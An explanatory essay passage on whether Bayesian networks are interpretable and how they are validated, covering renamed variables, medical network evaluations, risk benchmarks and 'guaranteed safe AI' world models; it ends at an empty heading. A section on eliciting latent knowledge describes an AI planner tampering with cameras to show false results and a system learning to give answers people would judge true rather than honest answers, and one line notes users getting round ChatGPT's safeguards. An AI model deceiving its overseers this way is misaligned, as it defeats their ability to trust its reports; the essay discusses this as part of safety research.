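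He applied the same test to diagrams. Some programs of the time recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the link looks much less impressive. The essay *Truly Part of You* goes further and replaces every name. The deleted names "don't grow back", it says, and nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

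John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied this test to Bayesian networks in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example was the familiar teaching network about rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement. If we replace the variable names with random strings, the network computes the same results. The same mathematics could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

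Wentworth conceded that such a model is useful and that linking its nodes to real objects isn't the problem it was meant to solve. But he thought interpretability consists of exactly this link. Researchers who study a neural network hope to find, for example, a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent for a Bayesian network would be to remove the labels and work out what each node stands for. He argued that we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons, and that a node labeled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron.

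### The alarm network without its names

We can run the test on the alarm network by renaming Fire as G17, Steam as G42 and Alarm as G88. G17 has a probability of 1% and G42 has a probability of 10%. If G88 is true, the probability of G17 rises to 14.0%, and if G42 is also true, it falls to 1.9%. A reader can still see that no arrow connects G17 and G42, and can still work out that evidence for one will count against the other once G88 is known. The sensitivity analysis would also give the same results.

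The reader, however, no longer has grounds to object to anything. The mistyped 0.05 would look as reasonable as the correct 0.50. Nobody would think of burnt toast as a missing cause of G88, or find it odd if hill climbing produced an arrow from G88 to G17. The tables could equally describe a car in which a rare engine fault and a common damp sensor both switch on a warning light.

Specialists also need the names to check the arrows. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) reports that specialists without statistical training don't naturally read independences from a network, and recommends asking them in ordinary language which variables are irrelevant to which. For the neighbor's call, we would ask whether knowing about a fire helps to predict the call once we know that the alarm rang. A household could answer that, but not the same question about a variable named G17.

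Readers can also detect some wrong names. Suppose someone swaps the labels Fire and Steam. The network still satisfies the laws of probability, but it now gives a 74.3% probability of "fire" whenever the alarm rings. Most readers would catch this quickly, because the table for Fire would imply a fire on one evening in ten. Once we add the mirror, the swapped network would also imply that fires fog it up. The calculation doesn't depend on the names, but a reviewer needs them, because a table makes a claim about the world only when combined with a name. The swap would be much harder to notice in a field where the reader has no idea how common each variable is.

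### What the structure shows without names

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a researcher in probabilistic programming distinguished interpretable structure from interpretable names. The researcher agreed that many methods for learning networks or programs give their variables uninformative names. But people usually design the set of models such a method chooses from, and they can give every model in it a meaningful structure. The researcher's example was a method that writes short programs to describe a series of measurements over time. A reader can tell from the program whether the series probably has a regular cycle, a steady trend or an abrupt change, whatever the measurements are called. The researcher also expected language models to help with naming, since people had begun using them to restore meaningful names to deliberately obscured code.

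The discussion also produced a good argument for the structure of Bayesian networks. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was doing Bayesian inference on a large network of variables, they would rightly consider this a major advance, even if they couldn't interpret the variables. Anyone who starts with a Bayesian network already knows that their model works this way.

These replies show that Wentworth's definition of interpretability is too narrow. Knowing how a system combines its variables is useful, and Creel would count it as functional transparency, but we can know this without knowing what the variables stand for. A cycle or a trend is a mathematical property, so a time-series program can display it without names. The structure of the alarm network, however, doesn't distinguish a fire from an engine fault.

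Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* defends symbols more strongly. It argues that nobody will ever find satisfactory meanings in the hidden layers of neural networks, because these networks lack symbols that combine by rules and have corresponding meanings. A neuron that responded reliably to trees would be some evidence against this claim. Even if the claim is right, we still can't use it to work out what the variables in the renamed alarm network stand for. Rules of combination can give us the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts, but G17 has no meaning to contribute.

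One commenter thought that Wentworth had made a true and important point but that his title was too strong, because interpretability also depends on a model's size. If a problem takes five unlabeled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the program is obviously easier to interpret. But hardly anyone would call either interpretable if the program needed a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion.

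The objection is correct, and a reader can even recover the names in a small network. With a list of the three original names, a reader could match them to the variables in the renamed alarm network in only six ways. The alarm must be the common effect, and fires are rarer than steamy showers, so the reader could find the right match in a minute. The 37 nodes of ALARM could be matched with their names in about 10⁴³ ways. The structure would rule out most of these, but a reader would need a great deal of medical knowledge to choose among the rest. The variables that a neural network learns don't come with a list of names. Whether a useful model of the world could stay small is a separate dispute.

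### Variables that someone defined and measured

Other commenters replied that people give the variables in a hand-built network their meaning when they decide how to measure them. The season can come from a calendar, and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. Renaming these variables would not change where their values come from, so someone who had lost the names could trace the values to their sources to find out what the variables stand for.

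This is the best reply to Wentworth, but it works better for some variables than for others. The table adds H, the hidden variable that a learning program might introduce to explain a link between fires and steam.

| Variable | What ties it to the world | What is left after the names are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A wire from the alarm | The wire |
| Steam | A humidity sensor in the bathroom | The sensor |
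| Fire | The builder's definition, and the records used to estimate its probability | The definition and records, if the builder kept them |
| H | Its probabilities and its arrows to other variables | The same probabilities and arrows |

Fire is the variable the household cares about most and the only one of the three original variables without a sensor. This is typical, because people build diagnostic networks to infer what they can't observe directly. A hospital can connect a blood-pressure monitor to a network, but there is usually no equivalent sensor for a disease.

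Even a sensor may not measure what its name suggests. Suppose the bathroom sensor reports steam whenever the air is humid enough, including on a muggy evening when nobody has showered. If humid air alone doesn't affect the alarm, the correct probability of fire when the alarm rings that evening is 49%, as it is for any bathroom without steam. The network will calculate 1.9%. Its arrows, tables and arithmetic are all correct, but the sensor that sets the variable called Steam is measuring humidity.

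Wentworth answered in the discussion that variables in large programs written by people often stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary software bugs are of this kind. He said the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems of the same size. Another commenter pointed out that this concession contradicts the title of the post. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison has to be between systems that can solve the same problems, and that people can't write the whole structure of a network by hand if it has to do what deep learning does. By then, the two sides mostly agreed about hand-built networks but disagreed about whether they were the relevant comparison.

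### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, guarded against vague names with a thought experiment called the clarity test, which Heckerman and Shachter (2013) describe in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future with certainty could say which state it is in without asking what its name means.

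Heckerman and Shachter use a node from their own diagram as an example of an unclear variable. "Cardiovascular status" could mean a patient's average blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, and it could refer to next year or the year after. They suggest that someone who applied the test might define it as the average diameter of the patient's major coronary arteries, as shown by an angiogram one year from now. They note that the clairvoyant can know the future only given the decisions still to be made. For example, whether a fire will still be burning in an hour depends on whether anyone phones the fire brigade.

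In the alarm network, Alarm passes the test fairly easily, but Fire does not. A clairvoyant would want to know whether a pan that flares up and goes out again counts as a fire. If it does, the probability of a fire on a given evening might be 0.05 instead of 0.01. With the same probability table for the alarm, the probability of fire when the alarm rings would then be 46% instead of 14.0%. Each number could be correct under its own definition. But a household would misread the result if it counted flaming pans as fires and the network's builder had taken the probability of fire from the fire brigade's call-outs.

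Experts, too, can read the same word differently without realizing it. Pathfinder's four specialists had different ranges in mind for "rare" Sternberg–Reed cells, so one pathologist would have called seven cells in a section "rare" and another would not. The two could have examined the same slide, entered different evidence and received different diagnoses from identical tables. This single case doesn't show how often such misunderstandings happen.

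Builders may also skip the definitions. *BARD* (2020) describes a system of the same name for building networks in groups, which prompts users to describe the variables and their states but does not require them to. This avoids delaying the work, but a later reader may have only a short name to show what a variable stands for.

The clarity test is useful and takes little effort, but it has limits. A variable can be precisely defined without being what anyone wanted to know. Artery diameter is much clearer than "cardiovascular status", but a patient may care more about chest pain. The test also applies only to the definition, not to the measurement, so it would not have exposed the problem with the humidity sensor.

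### Variables that a machine learned

H fails the clarity test. Even a clairvoyant who knew everything about the home couldn't say whether H was true, because nobody has defined it. A language model might suggest the name "old boiler", but to test that name, someone would have to find homes where the network gives H a high probability and inspect their boilers. Researchers test their interpretation of a neuron in much the same way, by collecting the inputs that activate it and checking what they have in common. Wentworth's comparison therefore holds for learned variables.

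A plausible name could even make matters worse, since a reader who sees "old boiler" has less reason to inspect any boilers. Wentworth suggested we may be lucky that deep learning has been more successful than its rivals, because unlabeled neurons at least make our ignorance obvious. That goes too far if someone has tested the names, but it is a fair warning about names that a machine supplied and nobody checked.

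### When the machine has no such concept

Some learned variables may have no human name, although we have assumed so far that each has one, even if it is hard to find. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was really happening. The model may contain the information that the pictures are false, but someone who looked only at the predicted pictures would not find it. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

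In the worst case, the machine's basic concepts differ from any that people could learn to use. For example, a network might model a home through the temperature, movement and chemical composition of thousands of small pockets of air, with no node called Fire. A candle, a gas ring and a burning pan would all appear as rising columns of hot gas, yet the burning pan counts as a fire partly because nobody wanted it there. Even if a physicist named every node correctly and checked every table, the household would still not know from the network whether to phone the fire brigade.

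The household would need a rule that translates the state of the air into "fire" or "no fire". It could try to learn the rule from evenings when people watched the camera footage and said whether there was a fire. One rule that fits these answers is "something is burning that nobody intended to burn". Another is "a person watching the footage would say there is a fire". The two rules agree whenever the footage is accurate and people judge it correctly, but they can give opposite answers if someone covers the camera. The records don't show which rule the program learned.

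*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows when examples are enough to determine such a translation. It considers a linear translation, in which each feature that matters to people is a weighted sum of the machine's features. Suppose people's rating of a fire's severity is a × heat + b × smoke. If heat and smoke were both 2 on every evening that people rated, and the rating was always 6, we know only that a and b add up to 3. If we add an evening with heat of 2, no smoke and a rating of 2, we can work out that a is 1 and b is 2. The ambiguity disappears if the situations that people understand are varied enough. This is encouraging, but it assumes that such a translation exists, and the network of air pockets may not contain anything that corresponds to what people intended.

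Shared concepts would not solve the whole problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every variable has a unique name and that a question can point to one of them. It proves that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on a system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true, like the second rule for the camera footage. Training may still produce an honest system in many cases, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the system.

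Nobody has to train an explicit network to report the probability of fire honestly, because anyone with the right software can compute the posterior of the node called Fire. This is an advantage only if the node stands for fires, and Friedl and colleagues assume this kind of agreement about names from the start.

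## Does a readable model match the world?

The network can describe the house badly even if its Fire node really stands for fires and every table contains the right numbers. Reading a model shows what its builders wrote down, but the most serious errors are often things they left out, such as a variable, an arrow, or a cause that two failures share. Finding these omissions usually requires validation, which means checking the model against the world.

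### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose a building's sprinklers have two water pumps, either of which can supply enough water to put out a fire. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 when it is needed. A network with no arrow between the pumps and no common cause above them treats their failures as independent, so it gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 that both fail.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from power cuts, which stop both pumps at once. A power cut has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with a probability of about 0.009. The probability that both fail is

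0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about eleven times the first answer. Yet each pump still fails 1% of the time, so an engineer who compared both tables with the maintenance records would find nothing wrong. The model omits a common cause, and a reader would need to know something about the building's wiring to notice.

A third pump on the same power supply would hardly help, because a power cut would stop all three. This kind of common-cause failure worried the Lewis group in the Reactor Safety Study.

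### Testing Pathfinder and MUNIN

A network can work well despite a false independence assumption. Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that the first version of Pathfinder, which treated all features as independent given the disease, worked so well that he, Nathwani and Eric Horvitz started a company to build similar systems for other types of tissue.

A network that counts the same evidence twice may still rank diseases correctly. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10% before testing, and two tests always give the same result because they measure the same thing. A positive result is ten times as probable with the disease as without it. After two positive results, the correct probability of disease is about 53%, but a network that treats the tests as independent gives 92%. Both figures make the disease more likely than not. The error matters little to a doctor who only wants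 to know what to investigate next, but a doctor considering a dangerous treatment needs an accurate probability.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compared a version of the system that assumed findings were independent with one that represented the dependencies among them. On 53 cases, the average rating of the system's diagnoses rose from about 8 out of 10 to about 9 with the dependencies included, and the study concluded that they were worth the cost of adding. The network also compared favorably with the expert whose knowledge it encoded, although this comparison can't reveal mistakes that the two share.

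Both versions also assumed that every patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990) explains. If a patient had two of them, or one that wasn't on the list, the network would still divide 100% of the probability among the listed diseases, as if exactly one were present. Heckerman considers the assumption well suited to surgical pathology, where it may rarely cause trouble, but if it did, checking the tables one at a time would not reveal the problem.

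*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN* (Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues, 1996) tested MUNIN, the 1,041-node network for nerve and muscle disorders, on 30 patients. Seven specialists who diagnose these disorders from electrical signals in muscles supplied the cases. For 11 cases, each specialist made a diagnosis, and the group tried to agree on one and then judged MUNIN's answer. For the other 19, the researchers compared MUNIN's diagnosis with that of the specialist who had supplied the case.

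The specialists considered MUNIN as good as an experienced neurophysiologist. It handled conflicting findings well and could diagnose patients who had several diseases at once. These results are impressive for a network of that size, but 30 cases are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if MUNIN had diagnosed all 30 correctly, its true error rate could still have been 9%. The researchers had also asked for patients with particular types of disorder, so the test couldn't show how MUNIN would handle a disease that its builders had overlooked.

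MUNIN's builders later separated several diseases that the network had lumped together as "diffuse neuropathy". They also added a correlation between carpal tunnel syndrome in the left and right wrists. A person who has the syndrome in one wrist is more likely to have it in the other, and leaving this out was the same kind of omission as the missing power supply. In another test on 30 cases, the revised network detected 94% of the disorders that were present and correctly ruled out 94% of those that were absent.

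### What 156 patients revealed

The most informative of these tests went badly at first. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (*Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, 2002) worked with two oncologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to build a network that infers how far a patient's esophageal cancer has advanced. They then entered the symptoms and test results of 156 patients and compared the most probable stage with the one in the medical records. The network was right for only 80 patients, or 51%. Always guessing the most common stage would have been right for 28%.

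Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues break down the network's errors by stage in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*. In 67 of its 76 wrong answers, the network gave a less advanced stage than the one recorded. It identified only six of the 42 patients recorded as stage IVA, the second most advanced of the six stages.

The researchers went through the records and found several causes. The oncologists agreed that the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. For some others, the record combined test results from before surgery with a stage that surgeons had established afterward. Many records also listed the lymph nodes the cancer had spread to but not the test that had shown this, so there was no test result to enter.

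The network also lacked some tests that doctors used. For one group of lymph nodes in the abdomen, it included only a new surgical test that most of these patients had probably never had. The oncologists had left out the others when they worked out the network's structure in eleven interviews of two to four hours each. The researchers added two tests for the abdominal nodes and one for nodes in the neck. They also corrected the records and entered the facts that had no test attached.

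The table compares the first results with those reported for the extended network in *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2003). The number of patients at each stage differs because the records were corrected.

| Recorded stage | Correct in the first test | Correct after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
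| III | 24 of 44 | 36 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 35 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 (51%) | 133 of 156 (85%) |

The large improvement came from extra variables and better records rather than more accurate probabilities. But 85% is probably too optimistic for new patients, because the patients used to calculate it had also revealed which variables were missing. Van der Gaag and Renooij wrote that these patients' data "had not been used in the construction of the network", and the experts had indeed supplied the original probabilities without the data. According to the earlier report, its figure of 86% was also probably slightly too high, because the researchers had entered the added facts as if the tests behind them were perfectly reliable.

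The overall percentage also doesn't show that the network never identified stage IIB correctly. There were only four to six such patients, so it is hard to tell whether this was chance or a fault in the network.

Counting correct answers also ignores how sure the network was. For one patient with stage III cancer, the network gave stage III 36%, stage IVA 35% and stage IVB 29%, which counted as correct. For another, it gave stage IIA 37.5% and the true stage, III, 37.1%, which counted as wrong. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities:

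Brier score = Σ (probability of a stage − 1 if it is the recorded stage, or 0 if not)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong stage scores 2. The "correct" patient scored 0.61 and the "wrong" one scored 0.56, so the second forecast was slightly better. The network's average was 0.29, compared with 0.83 for giving all six stages equal probabilities and 0.76 for using their shares in the data. Van der Gaag and Renooij suggest looking for modeling errors behind high individual scores. One patient with a recorded stage of IIA scored 1.52 because the network was confident of stage III.

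### Were the experts' numbers right?

The patient records allowed a rare comparison between experts' probabilities and data. Van der Gaag and colleagues could estimate 368 of the original network's 900 probabilities from the records. The experts' probability fell inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval in 250 of those 368 cases, or 68%.

This result is hard to interpret. If all the experts' probabilities had been right and the intervals had been exact, about 350 should have fallen inside their intervals. But the researchers used an approximation that works badly for small samples. If none of three patients had a symptom, the interval would contain only zero, and a sensible answer of 2% would count as a mismatch. Other intervals were so wide that almost any answer would fit. One estimate of 60% came from five patients, with an interval from 17% to 100%. The patients also came from the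 experts' own hospital, where the two oncologists and their colleagues had treated them.

Nobody could compare the other 532 probabilities with these records, because 13 of the network's 39 variables did not appear there and some combinations of values had not occurred in any patient. For example, a reader can find a number in the network for a short, ulcerating tumor that doesn't encircle the esophagus, but no patient in the hospital's records had such a tumor.

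### How much do imprecise numbers matter?

If rough probabilities are good enough, a network's builders can worry less about such gaps. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues) investigates this with experiments on medical networks. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) summarizes the findings and looks for an explanation.

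They took three parts of CPCS, the large medical network, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, and deliberately distorted the probabilities. For each probability p, they converted the odds to a logarithm, added a random amount and converted the result back:

new log₁₀ odds = log₁₀ [p / (1 − p)] + random error with standard deviation σ

With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 might become 0.98 or 0.29. The researchers also tried σ = 2 and σ = 3, which push most probabilities close to 0 or 1. They distorted the strengths of the causes, the leaks and the diseases' prior probabilities separately, and made ten distorted networks for each combination.

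The networks lost surprisingly little accuracy given how much noise Henrion and colleagues had added. They measured accuracy as the average probability that a network gave to the true state of each disease, present or absent. They concluded that including the right diseases, findings and relationships matters much more than getting the numbers exactly right.

This is partly because patients with many findings usually get posteriors near 0 or 1, which noise hardly changes. With all the evidence entered, the networks without added noise gave the truth an average probability of 0.978.

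The researchers' scoring method can also give equal scores to systems that lead to different treatment decisions. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. System A always gives it a probability of 70%. System B gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. Both systems score 0.58 on average (the paper prints 0.56, an addition error). But if doctors treat anyone whose probability exceeds 50%, doctors using system B would leave half of the patients untreated for no reason.

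The average also combined two kinds of error. Before the researchers added any noise, the networks gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.97 when a disease was absent, but only 0.73 when it was present. Noise in the causes' strengths lowered the second figure but had no detectable effect on the first.

The most important limitation is that the test patients were simulated. Henrion and colleagues needed far more cases than they had real patients, so they used the full CPCS network to generate them. The simulated patients' diseases therefore behaved exactly as CPCS assumes. The experiment shows how far a distorted copy departs from the original network, but it can't show how well either matches real patients.

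### A second look with real patients

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on HEPAR-II, a 70-variable network for diagnosing liver disease. Experts designed its structure, and its probabilities came from the records of 699 patients. Noise again did no harm, as measured by the average probability the network gave to the true diagnosis. That average even rose, probably because noise tends to make rare diseases look more common.

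Oniśko and Druzdzel then looked at individual patients and found that noise changed which disease was most probable. They therefore counted correct diagnoses instead, using HEPAR-II and seven smaller models they had learned from public medical data. In all eight, noise with a σ below about 0.2 hardly affected accuracy, and more noise reduced it. At a σ of 0.2, a typical error would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.86 or 0.72.

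Overconfident errors, which push probabilities toward 0 or 1, did the least damage, and underconfident errors did the most. This is fairly reassuring for networks built by experts, who tend to be overconfident. Oniśko and Druzdzel recommend that builders worry moderately about the numbers overall and focus on those that sensitivity analysis shows to be important.

These results are more relevant to medical practice than the earlier ones, because the patients were real. But the study still used each original model as the standard and measured how much noise degraded it. It did not test the effect of a missing disease or a false assumption of independence in any of the eight models, so we can learn little from it about the errors that caused the most trouble in the cancer network.

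### Why rare events are different

The case for rough numbers comes from diagnosis, where a doctor usually has many findings and wants to know which disease is most likely. But a safety engineer often has to predict how likely an accident is, and Henrion and colleagues themselves warned that predictions may be more sensitive to imprecise numbers than diagnoses are.

Suppose a serious fire requires three independent events, each with a probability of 0.01: a fire starts, one pump fails and the other pump fails. The probability of a serious fire is then one in a million. If each of the three numbers should have been three times as high, the true probability is 27 in a million. A biopsy might correct a doctor's poor first guess about a patient, but no later finding corrects this estimate. The engineer also has to know whether the probability is below some limit, whereas a doctor may only need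 to rank the possible diagnoses.

An average score can also hide a complete failure to predict rare events. On a typical evening in the alarm example, the probability of fire is 1%. A network that gives 1% every evening scores 0.9802 by Henrion and colleagues' measure. A network that gives 0%, treating fire as impossible, scores 0.99. The second network is worse but scores higher because, out of 100 evenings, it gains a little on each of the 99 without a fire and loses only a little on the one with a fire. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their measure can reward inaccurate probabilities. The Brier score would correctly rank the first network above the second, but only by a small margin.

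Even the finding about overconfidence may not carry over. When researchers count only correct diagnoses, it hardly matters if an unlikely disease gets 0.1% instead of 1%. For a safety limit, underestimating a small probability tenfold is a serious mistake because it could make a danger look acceptable. Nathwani's careless zero probabilities in Pathfinder showed that such errors can matter in diagnosis too.

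### Several teams, one installation

A model of an accident that has never happened can't be tested on past cases. Another way to check it is to ask several teams to analyze the same installation independently. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, organized a series of such exercises for nuclear safety systems.

The first dealt with a system that supplies a reactor with water in an emergency. The teams' estimates of its reliability differed considerably, though they all worked from the same plant documents. Amendola (1986), in *Uncertainties in systems reliability modelling*, concluded that how the teams modeled the system was a major source of the differences, not just the failure rates they used. They made different assumptions about what counted as a failure, which parts to include and how parts depended on each other. A reader could have followed one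 team's fault tree without learning that another competent team would have drawn a different one.

Later exercises covered common-cause failures and human error. In the human-error exercise, fifteen teams estimated how likely operators were to make certain mistakes, and their estimates could differ by orders of magnitude. Even teams that used the same method got different results.

Suppose two teams draw the same diagram of the two pumps and agree that each pump fails 1% of the time. One team assumes that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, and the other assumes that a hundredth do. The first team calculates a probability of 0.0011 that both pumps will fail, and the second calculates 0.0002. Both assumptions are easy to read, but choosing between them requires records of simultaneous failures, which are rare.

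Risk analyses of chemical plants have produced similar results. In the ASSURANCE project, which began in the late 1990s, seven European teams each analyzed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) reported in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams largely agreed on which accidents would be serious, but that their frequency estimates for some of these accidents differed by several orders of magnitude. The teams had used different sources for failure rates, defined the accidents differently and made different assumptions about how a gas release would develop and spread.

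Encouragingly, the teams agreed on what to worry about, and a plant's owner could use that agreement to decide where to put gas detectors or shut-off valves. But a regulator deciding whether the risk was below a numerical limit could have reached opposite decisions depending on which team did the analysis.

These exercises can show that a model's results are unreliable, but not which team was right. Close agreement would not have proved the results correct either, since every team could have used the same poor data or overlooked the same accident.

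### How often does anyone check?

In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed how people validate numerical risk models. They found that the subject had received little attention given how widely people use such models. The available evidence, including benchmark exercises, gave reason to doubt the models' accuracy. Many validations consist of peer review or a check that the analysts followed the proper procedure. These can find mistakes, but a model can pass both without anyone comparing its results with what actually happened.

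Medical networks are easier to test, because patients with common diseases are plentiful. *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 articles and found no generally accepted process for developing such networks. Published descriptions were often incomplete, which makes the networks harder for other researchers to assess. The review also found a gap between having an accurate network and having one that changes what doctors do.

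A network built entirely on expert opinion may have no data to test it against. In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) argued that builders can still check, for instance, whether the network covers everything that experts and the literature consider relevant, behaves sensibly in extreme situations, and agrees with other models of the same subject. An engineer who set both pumps' power supply to "off" and saw the network still predict a working pump would know that something was missing. Such checks can raise or lower confidence in the network, but they don't measure how often it is right.

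### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers have proposed measuring confidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each step. Several methods assign a number to the confidence in each step and use these numbers to calculate the confidence in the conclusion, in some cases with a Bayesian network.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that supporters usually defended a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway then constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

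Suppose an argument for a system's safety covers ten hazards. The evidence that engineers have controlled nine of them is conclusive, but there is no evidence about the tenth, which could kill people. Averaging the confidence in the ten steps gives 90%, which sounds high for a system that may be deadly. Multiplying them gives zero. But multiplying 99% confidence in each of a hundred steps gives only 37%, which is too low if the same evidence supports many of the steps.

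Anyone can read both rules, and each is easy to defend with an example that suits it. The counterexamples show that a precise, reproducible calculation of confidence can be wrong even when every step is visible. They don't prove that nobody could find a good method, and an engineer may still learn something from drawing the argument and looking for its weakest step.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

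The same studies also provide a good argument for explicit models. Henrion and colleagues argued that a belief network lets its builders distinguish errors in structure from errors in the numbers. Older expert systems mixed rough rules with rough scores, so it was often hard to tell which had caused an error. Pathfinder's builders could compare two versions of the system to see how much the independence assumption hurt its performance. The Ispra organizers could compare the teams' fault trees and trace much of the spread in their results to particular modeling choices.

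Explicit models are also easier to repair. The cancer network's builders added three tests without starting again, and MUNIN's builders split up one disease category. In the sprinkler example, someone who learned about the wiring could add a node for the power supply, draw an arrow from it to each pump and revise the pumps' tables, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A colleague who thought that shared causes accounted for a hundredth of the failures could change the relevant numbers and see the probability fall from 0.0011 to 0.0002. Two people who disagree about the result can find out which assumption they disagree about, even if they can't settle the disagreement.

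Repairs are not always this local. If a new cause affects twenty variables, the model's builder has to revise twenty tables. Correcting one of two errors that cancel out can also make the results worse. And someone has to notice the problem first. The cancer network's builders had 76 wrong answers to learn from, and most were wrong in the same direction. The owners of the two pumps would have much less evidence. If they tested both pumps together 1,000 times, they would have about a one in three chance of never seeing both fail, despite the shared cause. Switching off the power during a test would reveal that cause much faster, but they would only try it if somebody had thought to ask what the two pumps have in common.

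## What do AI safety proposals ask of a world model?

The owners of the two pumps wanted to know how likely their sprinklers were to fail. Some AI researchers want to answer the same kind of question about powerful AI systems, also by calculating from an explicit model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) groups several such proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its seventeen authors include Stuart Russell, who wrote the handbook article on Bayesian networks with Pearl.

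These proposals argue that testing alone can't provide strong guarantees, because testers may miss a failure that users find later. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

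Suppose an AI system monitors the alarm and the steam sensor and decides whether to phone the fire brigade. The world model is the alarm network, and the specification requires the probability of an unreported fire to be at most 0.002 per evening. The verifier checks what the system does in each of the four situations it can observe, and finds that it phones only if the alarm is ringing and there is no steam. The probability that there is a fire and the system reports it is therefore 0.00855. Since the probability of any fire is 0.01, the probability of an unreported fire is 0.00145, and the system passes.

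The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI makes its decisions, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands. But people have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be open to audit and, ideally, interpretable.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the alarm actually detects 80% of fires on evenings without steam, instead of the 95% in the network, the probability of an unreported fire is 0.0028, which is above the limit. The proof would still be correct, because it shows only that the probability calculated from the network is within the limit.

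How much the world model has to cover depends on the task. For an AI that translates code from one programming language to another, the model might describe only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker could do. An AI that diagnoses diseases would need a model of the human body and the environmental factors that affect it.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the household.

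| Level | World model | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the AI's design | An AI trained on past evenings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what will happen in the home |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they already have | A program that proposes many networks and should find the engineer's own network plausible |
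| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The alarm network, after specialists have checked it |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | An alarm table derived from the physics of smoke and the detector |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the AI never sends the command to switch off the alarm |

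A Bayesian network with causal arrows fits Level 3 most naturally. That level allows machine learning to help generate the models but requires that they be "fully audited by human domain experts". It is the only level defined by people checking the whole model. At Level 2, a reviewer could confirm that the program assigns substantial probability to the engineer's network without noticing that it also assigns substantial probability to a network in which alarms cause fires.

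Level 3 does not specify what a full audit involves. Experts might read every number, or read the arrows and test the network on cases. Either method could overlook an omission such as the pumps' shared power supply.

Level 3 also allows a distribution over several models, which is useful when experts disagree. Suppose one model of the pumps gives a probability of 0.0011 that both fail, another gives 0.0002, and the specification allows at most 0.001. If the experts consider the models equally likely, the average is 0.00065 and the sprinklers pass. If the experts can't say how likely each model is, they face what economists call Knightian uncertainty. A cautious verifier would then require both models to meet the limit, and the sprinklers would fail. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

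### Who would write the model?

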